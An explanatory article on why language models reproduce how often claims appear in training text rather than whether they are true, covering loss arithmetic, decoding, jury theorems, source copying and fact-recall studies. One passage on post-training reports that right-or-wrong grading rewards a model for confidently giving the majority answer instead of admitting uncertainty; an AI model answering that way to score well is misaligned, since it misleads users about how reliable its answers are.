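# When frequency in training data stands in for truth, and where it fails

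## What does it mean for frequency to stand in for truth?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. The large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining, a first stage in which they learn to predict a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, one small piece at a time. Developers filter the corpus for quality, but nobody marks each sentence true or false. Training can pick up which statements occur, how often, and alongside what else. A model that follows these patterns uses a statement's frequency in place of a check on its truth. If most texts that name the capital of France name Paris, the model will correctly answer "Paris". It will also say that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis if most texts on the subject say so, even though that is wrong.

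### Predicting the next token

*Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, describes the standard procedure. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 30,000 to 250,000. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that did come next, then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make that token slightly more probable in that context. This is repeated through the whole corpus, which for a recent model contains trillions of tokens.

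Training reduces the cross-entropy loss. For one token, this is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. The loss for the corpus is the average over all its tokens, and no term in it measures whether the text is true.

Suppose now that ten documents in the corpus answer a certain question, all in the same words up to the last token. Seven of them end in X and three in Y. Write p for the probability the model puts on X, and let the rest go to Y. The average loss over the ten documents is

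L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

Its slope, −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), is zero only at p = 0.7, where the loss is 0.61. The loss is 0.69 for a model that gives both answers equal probability (p = 0.5), and 0.76 for one that gives the majority answer too much (p = 0.9). The ideal predictor therefore gives X a probability of 0.7 and Y a probability of 0.3. These are the answer shares, the fraction of all texts answering the question that give each answer.

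Even if Y is the true answer, a model that put 90% on Y would have a loss of 1.64, more than two and a half times the minimum. Further training on these ten documents would push that probability back towards 30%.

The result holds for any number of answers. If their shares are q₁, q₂ and so on, and the model gives them probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected loss is −Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ. This is the sum of a term that depends only on the shares and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's probabilities from the shares, which is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. Sathe and Sarawagi (2024), in *Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions*, apply the same reasoning to a whole corpus. Once training has converged, they expect the model's probability for a token after "The United" to equal the fraction of occurrences of "The United"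 in the corpus that are followed by that token.

### From a share to an answer

The software still has to turn a probability of 0.7 into an answer, and the method it uses matters as much as the training. Sampling draws the answer at random according to the probabilities, so the toy model would answer X in seven conversations out of ten. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the model would answer X every time, whichever answer is true. Most settings in practice lie between the two and depend on the temperature, τ. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the 70/30 split unchanged, while 0.5 raises the chance of X to 84% and 0.2 raises it to nearly 99%.

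Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that people routinely confuse estimating a distribution with predicting a response. Estimating a distribution means reproducing the shares, while predicting a response means committing to one output. Committing to the likeliest output makes the fewest errors, but those errors are measured against the source of the text, not against the facts. Their example starts from survey figures in which 80% of American adults called the Earth round, 10% called it flat and 10% were unsure. In about one conversation in ten, a model that sampled from those shares would assert with full confidence that the Earth is flat. Taking the likeliest answer removes that error because the majority is right. In the seven-to-three case with Y true, taking the likeliest answer makes the model wrong every time instead of about seven times in ten.

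*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) shows how large the difference can be. The researchers invented a world of fictional people and places, simulated "experts" who each held some true and some false beliefs about it, and trained a small model on what the experts wrote. When the model sampled at temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert. When it chose the likeliest answer, it could do far better. With 100 experts who each had only a fifth of the facts right, it answered over 80% of the questions correctly. The experts' wrong answers were spread over many alternatives, so the correct answer was usually the most common one. This worked because the researchers had made each expert's errors independent of the others'. Human authors copy and learn from one another, so their errors often aren't independent.

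### Four kinds of frequency

"Frequency" can refer to at least four different quantities, and a good deal of loose argument about language models comes from sliding between them.

| Quantity | What it counts | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Mention count | Documents that state a fact or, as most studies measure it, name both things the fact connects | How many documents name both the quarterback Josh Allen and his team, the Buffalo Bills |
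| Answer share | Among texts that answer a question, the fraction giving one answer | Of the web pages on what knuckle-cracking does, the fraction that warn of arthritis |
| Popularity | How well known a person or thing is | How many people open Josh Allen's Wikipedia page |
| World frequency | How often something happens or holds | What proportion of deaths heart disease causes |

Mention count and answer share can vary independently. If seven documents give one answer and three give another, the shares are the same as when seven million give the first and three million the second, but a model has far more opportunity to learn the answers in the second case. A fact that appears in one obituary and nowhere else has an answer share of 100% and a mention count of one.

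Popularity is the easiest of the four to look up, so researchers have often used it in place of the mention count, but this loses information. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled which person, place or thing each passage of English Wikipedia referred to, including indirect references such as "the team", and trained small models on the text. They then quizzed the models and compared several possible predictors of a correct answer. The number of passages mentioning both the question's subject and its answer was the best predictor, ahead of page views for either one.

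*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compares Wikipedia page views with how often the names of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products occur in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the open OLMo models. The rank correlation averaged 0.76, where 1 means an identical ordering and 0 means no relation. That figure somewhat overstates how well page views track exposure in training data, because the sample consisted of the 200 most-named and the 200 least-named items of each type, and almost any measure can tell such extremes apart. The correlation was 0.41 within the most-named group and 0.10 within the least-named group. Page views are therefore a poor guide to exposure for obscure subjects, where researchers most need one. Even a perfect count of a person's name would not show how many documents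 give that person's birthplace.

Unlike the other three, world frequency is a fact about events, whether or not anybody writes about them. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from* compares causes of death in the United States with the coverage they received. Heart disease accounted for 29% of deaths but 2.8% of the *New York Times* coverage of the causes in the comparison. Accidents accounted for 7.8% of deaths and 9.7% of the coverage. Even if every article was accurate, a person or program that used the amount of coverage to estimate the risk of each cause of death would be badly wrong.

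### What later training can change

Pretraining produces a base model, which predicts text. Developers then train it further to answer questions, in stages together called post-training. One of these stages, supervised fine-tuning, keeps the cross-entropy loss but uses a much smaller set of chosen questions with good answers. In the toy example, fine-tuning on documents that answer Y would raise Y's share above three in ten.

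Reinforcement learning changes the training objective. In the common version, which uses human feedback, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training makes highly rated answers more probable. As Wagner and Abend point out, the reward attaches to a single answer, so putting all the probability on the highest-scoring answer maximises it. Developers usually limit this by adding a penalty for straying far from the earlier model. Because the reward depends on raters' preferences, they can overturn a seven-to-three majority for X if they know that Y is correct, but they will entrench it if they believe X.

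Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, report that post-training reduces some errors copied from the corpus, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But it also worsened the calibration of OpenAI's GPT-4. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave to its answers on multiple-choice questions matched how often those answers were right. Afterwards they matched less well. Kalai and colleagues also object to how developers grade their models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under such a rule, a model that is split 70/30 always does better to answer X than to admit the split, so the pressure to score well favors answering X, as greedy decoding does.

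### Where frequency and truth come apart

In the simplest case, a true fact hardly appears in writing. Thousands of texts give Einstein's birthday, while an ordinary person's may appear once. Most facts are this rare, and researchers call them long-tail facts. They are mentioned too few times for the model to learn them, even when no wrong answer appears more often.

Other facts go unwritten because everybody knows them. People tend to write about the unusual and leave out the obvious, which is called reporting bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) attributes it to efficiency and cooperation in conversation, since speakers leave out what their listeners already know. In *Reporting bias and knowledge acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text and found "was late" some fifteen times as often as "was on time", and "murdered" about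 four times as often as "breathed". Counting mentions can therefore mislead even when every text is accurate and the rarely mentioned event happens close to 100% of the time.

If Y is true in the seven-to-three example, the more common answer is a popular mistake. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call the resulting error an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that the training objective favours because it is likely in the training text. They contrast it with a wrong answer to a multiplication problem, which shows that a model has learned its data too poorly. Learning the data better fixes the multiplication error but can make an imitative falsehood more likely.

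Finally, a correct claim may be outnumbered because it is new, or because only a minority holds it. For decades medical texts gave stress and acid as the causes of stomach ulcers. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren linked ulcers to a bacterium in the 1980s, almost no texts contained the better answer, and the older texts did not disappear. The wrong answer was more frequent, as with a popular mistake, but the older texts may have reflected the best evidence of their day, so judging their writers' general reliability would not reveal the error.

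### Why a real model is more than a tally

The toy example used one question with fixed wording, but wording varies in real text. Suppose the seven documents that support X phrase it in seven different ways, while the three that support Y use identical wording. Each version of X then has a 10% share and the single version of Y has 30%, so the most likely complete answer is Y, even though most of the documents support X. The shares also depend on context. If textbooks favour Y and discussion forums favour X, the model should give Y a higher probability after a question phrased like a textbook exercise than after one phrased like a forum post.

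The more important departure is that the model uses one set of parameters for every question. Long stretches of text seldom repeat exactly, so for most questions the model has no answer frequencies to reproduce and has to extend patterns learned from other text. A model that has learned subtraction from many correct examples can solve a problem it has never seen, and might answer correctly even where the training data gives a wrong answer to a particular problem. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) reports a modest effect of this sort. Pure copying of frequencies would have given correct solutions 50% of the probability. A small model gave them 59% when the competing errors were random, but showed no such advantage when the errors followed one consistent false rule.

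Generalising does not guarantee truth either, since a model can also generalise from what usually sounds true. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested saved copies of models from successive points in pretraining. They showed each copy some plainly true and plainly false statements, then asked about surprising ones, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. The models moved back and forth between tracking what was true and tracking what sounded true, rather than improving steadily. In a related test, the models saw simple worked additions and subtractions whose answers ran 1, 2, 3, followed by a problem whose answer broke the sequence. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, although its results on common benchmarks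 were stable throughout pretraining. The ability to do the sum and the tendency to continue the pattern evidently coexist in one model, and which of them produces the answer can change within a small fraction of the training run.

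## When is a claim that is repeated more often more likely to be true?

A model that picks the most likely answer gives the one found in most of the texts it learned from. In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet worked out how often a majority of voters will be right, given how often each voter is right. His theorem is still the main argument for trusting the most common answer, but the argument fails when the theorem's assumptions don't hold.

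### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them true. Each voter picks the true answer with the same probability p, and the voters are independent, meaning that one voter being right doesn't change the probability that another is. If p is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

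With eleven voters, the majority is right when at least six of them are:

P = Σ C(11, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to k = 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of eleven. If each is right 60% of the time, the chance that exactly six are right is 22%, the chance of exactly seven is 24%, and the total up to eleven is 75%. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, give 93% for 51 voters and 98% for 101. Very slight competence needs far larger numbers. Voters who are right 51% of the time produce a correct majority 53% of the time when there are eleven of them, and only 74% of the time when there are 1,001.

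By the same arithmetic, adding voters makes a correct majority less likely if each voter is right only 40% of the time. Eleven such voters produce a correct majority about 25% of the time, and 101 do so about 2% of the time.

These figures apply before the votes are counted. Once they are counted, Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the probability that a claim X is true. If voters are right 60% of the time, each vote for X multiplies the odds that X is true by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote against divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, a vote of seven to three for X puts the odds at about 5 to 1, or 84%, and a vote of seventy to thirty puts them above ten million to one. The odds depend on the margin, which is four votes in the first case and forty in the second, but next-token training fits the model to the share, which is 70% in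 both. So even where all of Condorcet's assumptions hold, the model's probability for an answer is not the probability that the answer is true.

A large count measures how strongly voters lean towards one answer, but not whether that answer is true. Voters who are right 70% of the time and voters who are wrong 70% of the time produce the same 70-30 split, so we need outside knowledge to tell which group we have.

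### One truth, many possible errors

Questions with only two possible answers are the hardest for a majority to get right, because everyone who is wrong chooses the same wrong answer. Most factual questions have one right answer and many wrong ones, and List and Goodin proved that Condorcet's result extends to them. If each voter is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one, then the right answer is the most likely to get the most votes, and with enough voters it almost certainly will. If there are ten equally tempting wrong answers, each voter needs to be right only slightly more than one time in eleven.

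How much this helps depends on how the errors are distributed. In the table below, every source is right 40% of the time, and each entry is the probability that the true answer gets more votes than any other.

| How the wrong 60% divides | 11 sources | 51 sources | 101 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one answer | 0.247 | 0.074 | 0.021 |
| 35% and 25% | 0.410 | 0.605 | 0.692 |
| 30%, 20% and 10% | 0.512 | 0.770 | 0.873 |
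| 6% on each of ten answers | 0.81 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

The two middle rows come from List and Goodin. The top row follows from their figures for sources that are right 60% of the time, and the bottom row applies the same method to ten wrong answers. The sources are equally reliable in every row, yet with 101 of them the true answer goes from almost certain to lose to almost certain to win.

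The simulated experts in the previous section did so well together, when each had only a fifth of the facts right, because their errors were scattered across many different wrong answers. Slips of the pen and half-remembered dates also tend to scatter. Errors cluster when one wrong answer is especially tempting, and people who are wrong about the capital of Australia mostly say Sydney. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer, so the correct answer is the more common one only if more than half of people give it.

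### When sources share their evidence

Sources can fail to be independent even when none of them copies another. Jurors who vote in secret do not influence one another's votes, but they have all heard the same witnesses, so a witness who lies convincingly will mislead many of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls such influences common causes, and includes shared evidence, shared concepts and shared methods among them. Common causes produce correlated errors. Polling several language models has the same problem when the models have learned from much the same text.

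One way to secure independence is to hold the shared evidence fixed and ask how often voters are right given that evidence. Their remaining errors may then be independent. But on some questions the shared evidence is misleading, and each voter is more often wrong than right. According to the entry, holding more of the common causes fixed to secure independence makes it harder to maintain that voters are competent in every case.

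Suppose the available evidence points to the right answer on 80% of questions and to the wrong answer on the other 20%. Suppose also that each source is right 60% of the time on the first group and 40% of the time on the second. A single source is then right on 56% of all questions, and a majority of eleven is right on 65%. As the number of sources grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 80% but never exceeds it, because adding sources makes a wrong majority more likely on questions where the evidence is misleading.

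The 56% average would satisfy Condorcet's condition, and someone who tested these sources on a broad quiz would find that the majority is usually right. But that overall result would not reveal the particular questions on which the majority is nearly always wrong.

### Ten copies of one page

Copying is the extreme case of shared evidence. Suppose a web page gives one of two possible answers to a question, and nine others copy it word for word. If the author is right 60% of the time, the answer on all ten pages still has a 60% chance of being right. If ten independent authors of the same quality all gave that answer, the chance would be about 98% (odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1). *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) gives examples of false news stories that spread from site to site this way, including a premature obituary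 of Steve Jobs and a report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the argument a general form in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He asked whether a novice, faced with two experts who disagree, may side with the one whom more experts support. His main counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Call the guru X, a follower Y and the claim H. Learning that X believes H multiplies the odds on H by some factor that depends on X's reliability. Learning that Y believes it too multiplies them again, by

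P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

For a blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so the factor is 1 and the odds don't change. The factor is also 1 if Y adopts only 80% or 40% of X's beliefs, as long as Y adopts true and false ones equally often. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

A second person's agreement with a claim adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second person may have reached the belief independently, such as through another experiment, or may have examined the first person's reasons and been ready to reject them. A small group whose members think for themselves can therefore provide stronger evidence than a larger group whose members do not. Goldman writes that if creationists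 outnumbered evolutionary scientists, that would not incline him to tell a novice to trust the creationists.

John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may presume experts are independent until they have evidence of a connection. Goldman replied that this presumption is unsafe because specialists in one field so often learn from a common third party. The presumption is at least as unsafe for web pages, which anyone can copy in seconds.

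Other philosophers have disputed how widely Goldman's argument applies. Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), grants that relying on how many people hold a view is often a bad idea, but denies that non-independent opinions are worthless in general. He holds that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing. Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013, arguing that there is no good account of the kind of dependence that would make an extra opinion worthless among equally rational, equally informed people.

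Barnett, in *Belief Dependence* (2019), explains Lackey's reasoning through a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad checked Beth's work, or at least satisfied himself that she was good at logic, his agreement gives an onlooker some evidence that the answer is right. Lackey calls this kind of reliance autonomous dependence. If Chad would have copied any answer, his agreement is worthless as evidence, but Lackey attributes this to his irrationality. A person who copies blindly is not Beth's equal as a reasoner, so the case does not concern agreement among equals.

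By Goldman's ratio, a copier who checks carefully can add more support to a claim than a second independent source. Suppose Beth is right 60% of the time, and Chad copies her answers but corrects half of her mistakes and never changes a right answer to a wrong one. They then agree on the truth 60% of the time and on the same error 20% of the time, so when they agree, the odds that they are right are 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. If two independent students as accurate as Beth agreed, the odds would be only 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance.

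Barnett's example suggests that widespread agreement can fail to add evidence even when everyone is rational. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex from its strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. One person uses an equally reliable and foolproof method based on head movements. No one has copied anyone else. Yet if the millions say "male" and the one says "female", an onlooker should be undecided, because only two methods disagree. Barnett concludes that two sources count as one if an onlooker could have predicted with certainty that the second would agree with the first. This criterion covers both blind copying and shared methods.

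Many real cases fall between the extremes. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, by Alves and Posselt, gives the example of two specialists who base a belief on the same new book, each judging it with their own expertise. The second specialist's endorsement still adds something. The dispute is therefore about copiers who use some judgment, since mechanical copies have little or no value as evidence. A site that automatically republishes an encyclopedia article and an editor who verifies the article before reusing it may put identical sentences into a pretraining corpus. The training loss treats those sentences alike and counts ten copies ten times, whether or not anyone checked them.

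*Value of independence between experts* (2024) argues that probabilistic independence does not by itself make a group more reliable. It disputes Finnur Dellsén's attempted proof that a hypothesis is more likely to be true when more autonomous experts agree on it. Condorcet's arithmetic supports this objection for sources that are wrong more often than right. If each source is right 40% of the time, eleven copies of one source are also right 40% of the time, but the majority of eleven independent sources is right only 25% of the time.

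### Finding the copies

Page owners rarely say that they have copied, so database researchers who need to merge conflicting records from many websites have developed ways to infer it, in a field called truth discovery. The central idea in Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava's *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009) is that shared mistakes are evidence of copying. Two careful sources will agree on many true values even without copying, because each fact has only one. They will seldom give the same false value, out of the many possible, unless one copied the other or both copied a third.

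In their formulas, a shared error is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared true value. In one test they assumed that an independent source errs 20% of the time, that each item has 100 possible false values, and that a copier copies 80% of its values. Two independent sources then give the same false value for an item with probability 0.2²/100, or 0.0004, while a copier and its original do so with probability 0.16. One shared error therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 400. A shared true value multiplies them by only 1.2, and a disagreement divides them by 5. If the initial probability that one source copies the other is 20%, a single shared error raises it to 99% without any other evidence.

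Recognising shared errors requires knowing which values are false, but finding that out requires discounting the copies. Dong and colleagues therefore alternate between the two tasks. Their program takes a provisional vote, uses the result to estimate which sources copied from others, and votes again with probable copies given less weight. It repeats these steps until the answers settle.

In one example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. One source is entirely correct. Another contains three errors, and two more copied from it, one of them adding a further mistake. A simple majority vote gets three of the five scientists wrong. Discounting the copies corrects two of those errors, and giving more weight to accurate sources corrects the third. Weighting by accuracy without checking for copying would have made matters worse, because the copied source and one of its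 copiers agree with the majority most often and would have appeared the most accurate.

The researchers then tried the method on real data, 877 online bookstores' listings of authors for 1,263 computer-science books. They checked the results for 100 randomly chosen books against the covers. Simple voting found the correct author list for 71% of them. Discounting probable copies raised this to 83%, also weighting stores by accuracy raised it to 87%, and also allowing for similar spellings raised it to 89%. A simple vote among only the stores that others copied most was right for 58% of the books, so being widely copied was poor evidence of reliability.

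The method detects copying best when sources share unusual errors. Two sources may independently give the same wrong answer if it is common, so Dong and colleagues note that a frequent false value is only weak evidence of copying. Their program may even classify such a value as true. A shared misspelling of an author's name is therefore stronger evidence of copying than a shared popular myth.

### Why people believe what they have heard before

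People are also more inclined to accept a statement they have met before, whether or not it is true. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino demonstrated this experimentally in 1977, and psychologists now call it the illusory truth effect. *Truth from familiar turns of phrase* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2020) cites a meta-analysis that puts the average effect at 0.49 standard deviations. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

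The effect depends only loosely on what the earlier statement asserted. Zhang and Schwarz describe one experiment in which reading that crocodiles sleep with their eyes open made people more willing to believe later that crocodiles sleep with their eyes closed. In another, repeated warnings that a claim was false increased belief in it after a delay.

Researchers tested whether familiar wording could make a new claim seem true. In six billion words of online news, they found that "more than" and similar phrases tend to precede large numbers, while "less than" and similar phrases tend to precede small ones. They then gave 329 people eight factual claims, such as "less than 5% of tax returns are audited." Each number was the median guess from a separate group, so if wording made no difference, about half of the participants should have accepted "more than" and half "less than". People more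 often accepted the versions that paired the number with the phrase that usually precedes it. The preference persisted in another study, even though participants knew that the number was arbitrary and came from their own postal code.

Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach argued in 2010 that relying on this feeling is reasonable if most of what one hears is true. A statement that seems familiar probably comes from what one has heard before, so if 90% of that is true, roughly 90% of familiar statements are too. The argument supports the habit in general, but it has the same weakness as an average competence of 56%, because what one has heard may be 90% true overall and still mostly false on one subject. People also can't tell from familiarity alone whether they heard a claim from two witnesses or twice from the same one. When an experimenter shows someone the same sentence twice, the repeat carries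 no new evidence by Goldman's test, but belief in the sentence still rises. Advertisers and propagandists can exploit this by repeating a claim.

### Who writes, and about what

Condorcet's jurors all vote, but authors choose whether to write, and the choice can depend on what they believe. Suppose that of 100,000 people, 95,000 know some fact and 5,000 hold an odd belief that contradicts it. The fact is so obvious that only one in a thousand of those who know it writes it down, which makes 95 texts. The odd belief excites its holders, and one in twenty of them publishes it, which makes 250. The true answer appears in 28% of the texts, although 95% of the people are right and nobody has copied anyone. Frequency can mislead even when no one is mistaken. For example, authors mention murders more often than breathing because breathing is too ordinary to report.

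A count of texts is therefore a good guide to truth under four conditions:

1. The sources are competent on the question at hand, and not just on average. With two possible answers they must be right more than half the time, and with many possible answers less will do.
2. The sources are independent, so that an error in one does not make the same error likelier in the others.
3. Their errors scatter, so that no single wrong answer attracts as many sources as the truth does.
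4. Whether a thing gets written down does not depend on how obvious it is.

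## How many mentions does a fact need before a model can recall it?

How often a claim appears in training texts can guide a model to the truth only if the model has learned what those texts state. Researchers have tried to find out how many mentions a model needs to learn a fact by counting documents in training corpora that some developers have published, then testing the models trained on them.

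### Counting Dante and Florence

In one of the first large studies of this kind, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023, preprint 2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues estimated how many training documents could have taught a model the answer to each question in a quiz. They ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to entries in a database of people, places and things, over 2.1 terabytes of text from five corpora. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they then counted the documents that mentioned both Dante Alighieri and Florence.

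A document can name both Dante and Florence without stating that Dante was born there. To see how often this happened, the researchers picked 300 questions and read one counted document for each. They found that 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the rest contained nothing useful. The researchers put the method's precision at about 60%, which includes the documents that were only relevant. Since only a third gave the answer, a mention count of 30 in their results corresponds to roughly ten documents from which a model could have learned the fact.

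The questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia, and Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The models had between 125 million and 176 billion parameters and answered from memory, using greedy decoding, after seeing four sample questions with answers. The largest, BLOOM-176B, got about 25% of the TriviaQA questions right when there were around 10 relevant documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000. Model size also affected accuracy. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter model in the same family.

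Accuracy also rose with the number of documents that named only the subject or only the answer. But for questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, those counts didn't predict accuracy. A famous subject seems to help mainly because more documents connect it to the answer.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are just harder. They took Natural Questions items that five people had answered and scored each person against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst. This makes it unlikely that the rare questions were ambiguous or badly worded. It does not show that people would remember rare facts better, because these people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them.

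The strongest evidence comes from retraining a model without the relevant documents. The researchers first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of web pages. They then picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of mention counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few, and the deletion made little difference there. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, so the second model also had less training and was slightly worse in general. This weakens the comparison, but a slight general decline would not explain why the loss was concentrated on the questions that had lost the most documents.

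### Why there is no single threshold

In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight small models of four designs on English Wikipedia and counted the sentences that named both halves of each fact. A model got a fact right if it ranked the true statement above versions with other answers filled in. The models were right on 26% to 33% of facts with fewer than 1,024 mentions and on 79% to 89% of facts with more. Within each design, the larger model did better on the rarer facts but not consistently better on the common ones.

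The split at 1,024 was the researchers' choice and does not mark a jump. They also fitted a smooth curve to the results, in which the chance of a correct answer after x mentions is

F(x) = 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^α,

where a larger α means that a model learns more from each mention. The best model had an α of 0.12. The formula gives it a 12% chance of being right with no mentions, 34% with ten, 49% with a hundred and 62% with a thousand. Each tenfold increase removes about a quarter of the remaining errors. The curve is too pessimistic about common facts, since this model actually answered 85% of the questions with 1,024 or more mentions. But it does capture the gradual improvement among rare facts, where no particular number of mentions separates the known from the unknown.

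The number of times a fact is mentioned predicts recall about as well early in training as at the end. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested copies of the open model OLMo-7B saved during training on 1,197 facts in twelve languages. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's mention count and the chance of recalling it was 0.95 after 125 billion tokens and 0.93 at the end, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. English accuracy reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and then hardly improved, although training continued to 1.7 trillion.

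Such a high correlation describes groups of facts better than single ones. For each language, Liu and colleagues looked for the document count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it missed. In English this cut-off was 108 documents, and it classified 82% of the facts correctly. In Arabic it was 3,485, which classified 83% correctly, and in Spanish it was 12, which classified 60% correctly.

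These figures vary so much partly because a model can learn a fact in one language and use it in another. In English, the model recalled only seven facts whose counts fell below the cut-off, but in each of the other languages it recalled between 134 and 384. The researchers attribute most of these to transfer from English, which is easiest when names look alike, as "Bulgaria" and the Catalan "Bulgària" do. As evidence, they found that the model's internal representations of a question and its English version were more alike for these facts than for the rare facts it missed. However, many of the rare facts it recalled concerned continents and religions, where there are few possible answers and a guess is often right.

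Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined what frequent exposure changes inside a model. A model represents each name as a long list of numbers. For some relations, one fixed linear formula converts any subject's numbers into the numbers for its answer, such as Miles Davis to the trumpet and Cat Stevens to the guitar. The researchers tested how well these formulas reflect what the model does by using them to edit its internal numbers, for instance to make it answer that Miles Davis played the guitar.

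The edits worked more than 90% of the time once the subjects and answers in a relation had occurred together often enough. This took about 1,000 joint occurrences on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for the similarly sized GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B, regardless of how early in training they came. Yet a model can recall facts without this internal form. OLMo-7B named the constellation of a star correctly 84% of the time, although each star and its constellation had occurred together about 21 times on average. The edits worked on only 44% of these facts, and the researchers do not know how the model recalls them.

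### A fact and its inverse

A document that names both Diego Maradona and his brother Raul adds one to the mention counts for both "Diego has a brother named Raul" and "Raul has a brother named Diego". If recognition depended only on mention counts, a model should recognise both statements equally well.

*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tested relations that hold in both directions, such as marriage, using pairs in which one name occurred at least 100,000 times in the training corpus and the other fewer than 1,000 times. OLMo2-32B answered yes-or-no questions about 1,005 such couples. It recognised 71% of the marriages when the question began with the famous person and 45% when it began with the obscure one. For siblings the gap was 11 points. That gap shrank to 5 points when the less famous name occurred 1,000 to 10,000 times, and to less than 1 point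 when it occurred more often. When both names were common, the order made no significant difference for any relation.

He and colleagues suggest that famous people usually come first in sentences about their relatives, so the model mostly learns the link in that direction. But all the statements in their test were true, so a model that was more likely to answer "yes" after a famous name would have produced the same gap without recalling more facts. Tests in which models must produce a name still show a similar effect, which researchers call the reversal curse. A model can correctly answer that Oasis played their first show at the Boardwalk club and still fail when someone asks which band played its first show there.

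### Facts that models store but cannot recall

A bigger model might make rare facts easier to learn. Kandpal and colleagues plotted the BLOOM models' accuracy on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size, and the points lay close to a straight line. They extended the line to estimate how large a model would need to be to match people, or a strong system trained for the task, and the result was absurdly large. The paper's introduction gives a quadrillion (10¹⁵) parameters, about 5,700 times as many as BLOOM-176B, while its detailed analysis gives more than 10¹⁸. This thousandfold difference suggests that such a long extrapolation can't produce a precise estimate.

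The researchers did not expect more data to help much either. Using five times as much text usually brought small gains, and facts that were rare in one of the five corpora tended to be rare in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Retrieval looked more promising. When the researchers gave models a paragraph containing the answer, accuracy rose most on rare facts, and the models did best on questions about the rarest facts, as people had. An ordinary keyword search that supplied three Wikipedia paragraphs also helped at every level of rarity, though it found the right paragraph slightly less often for rare facts.

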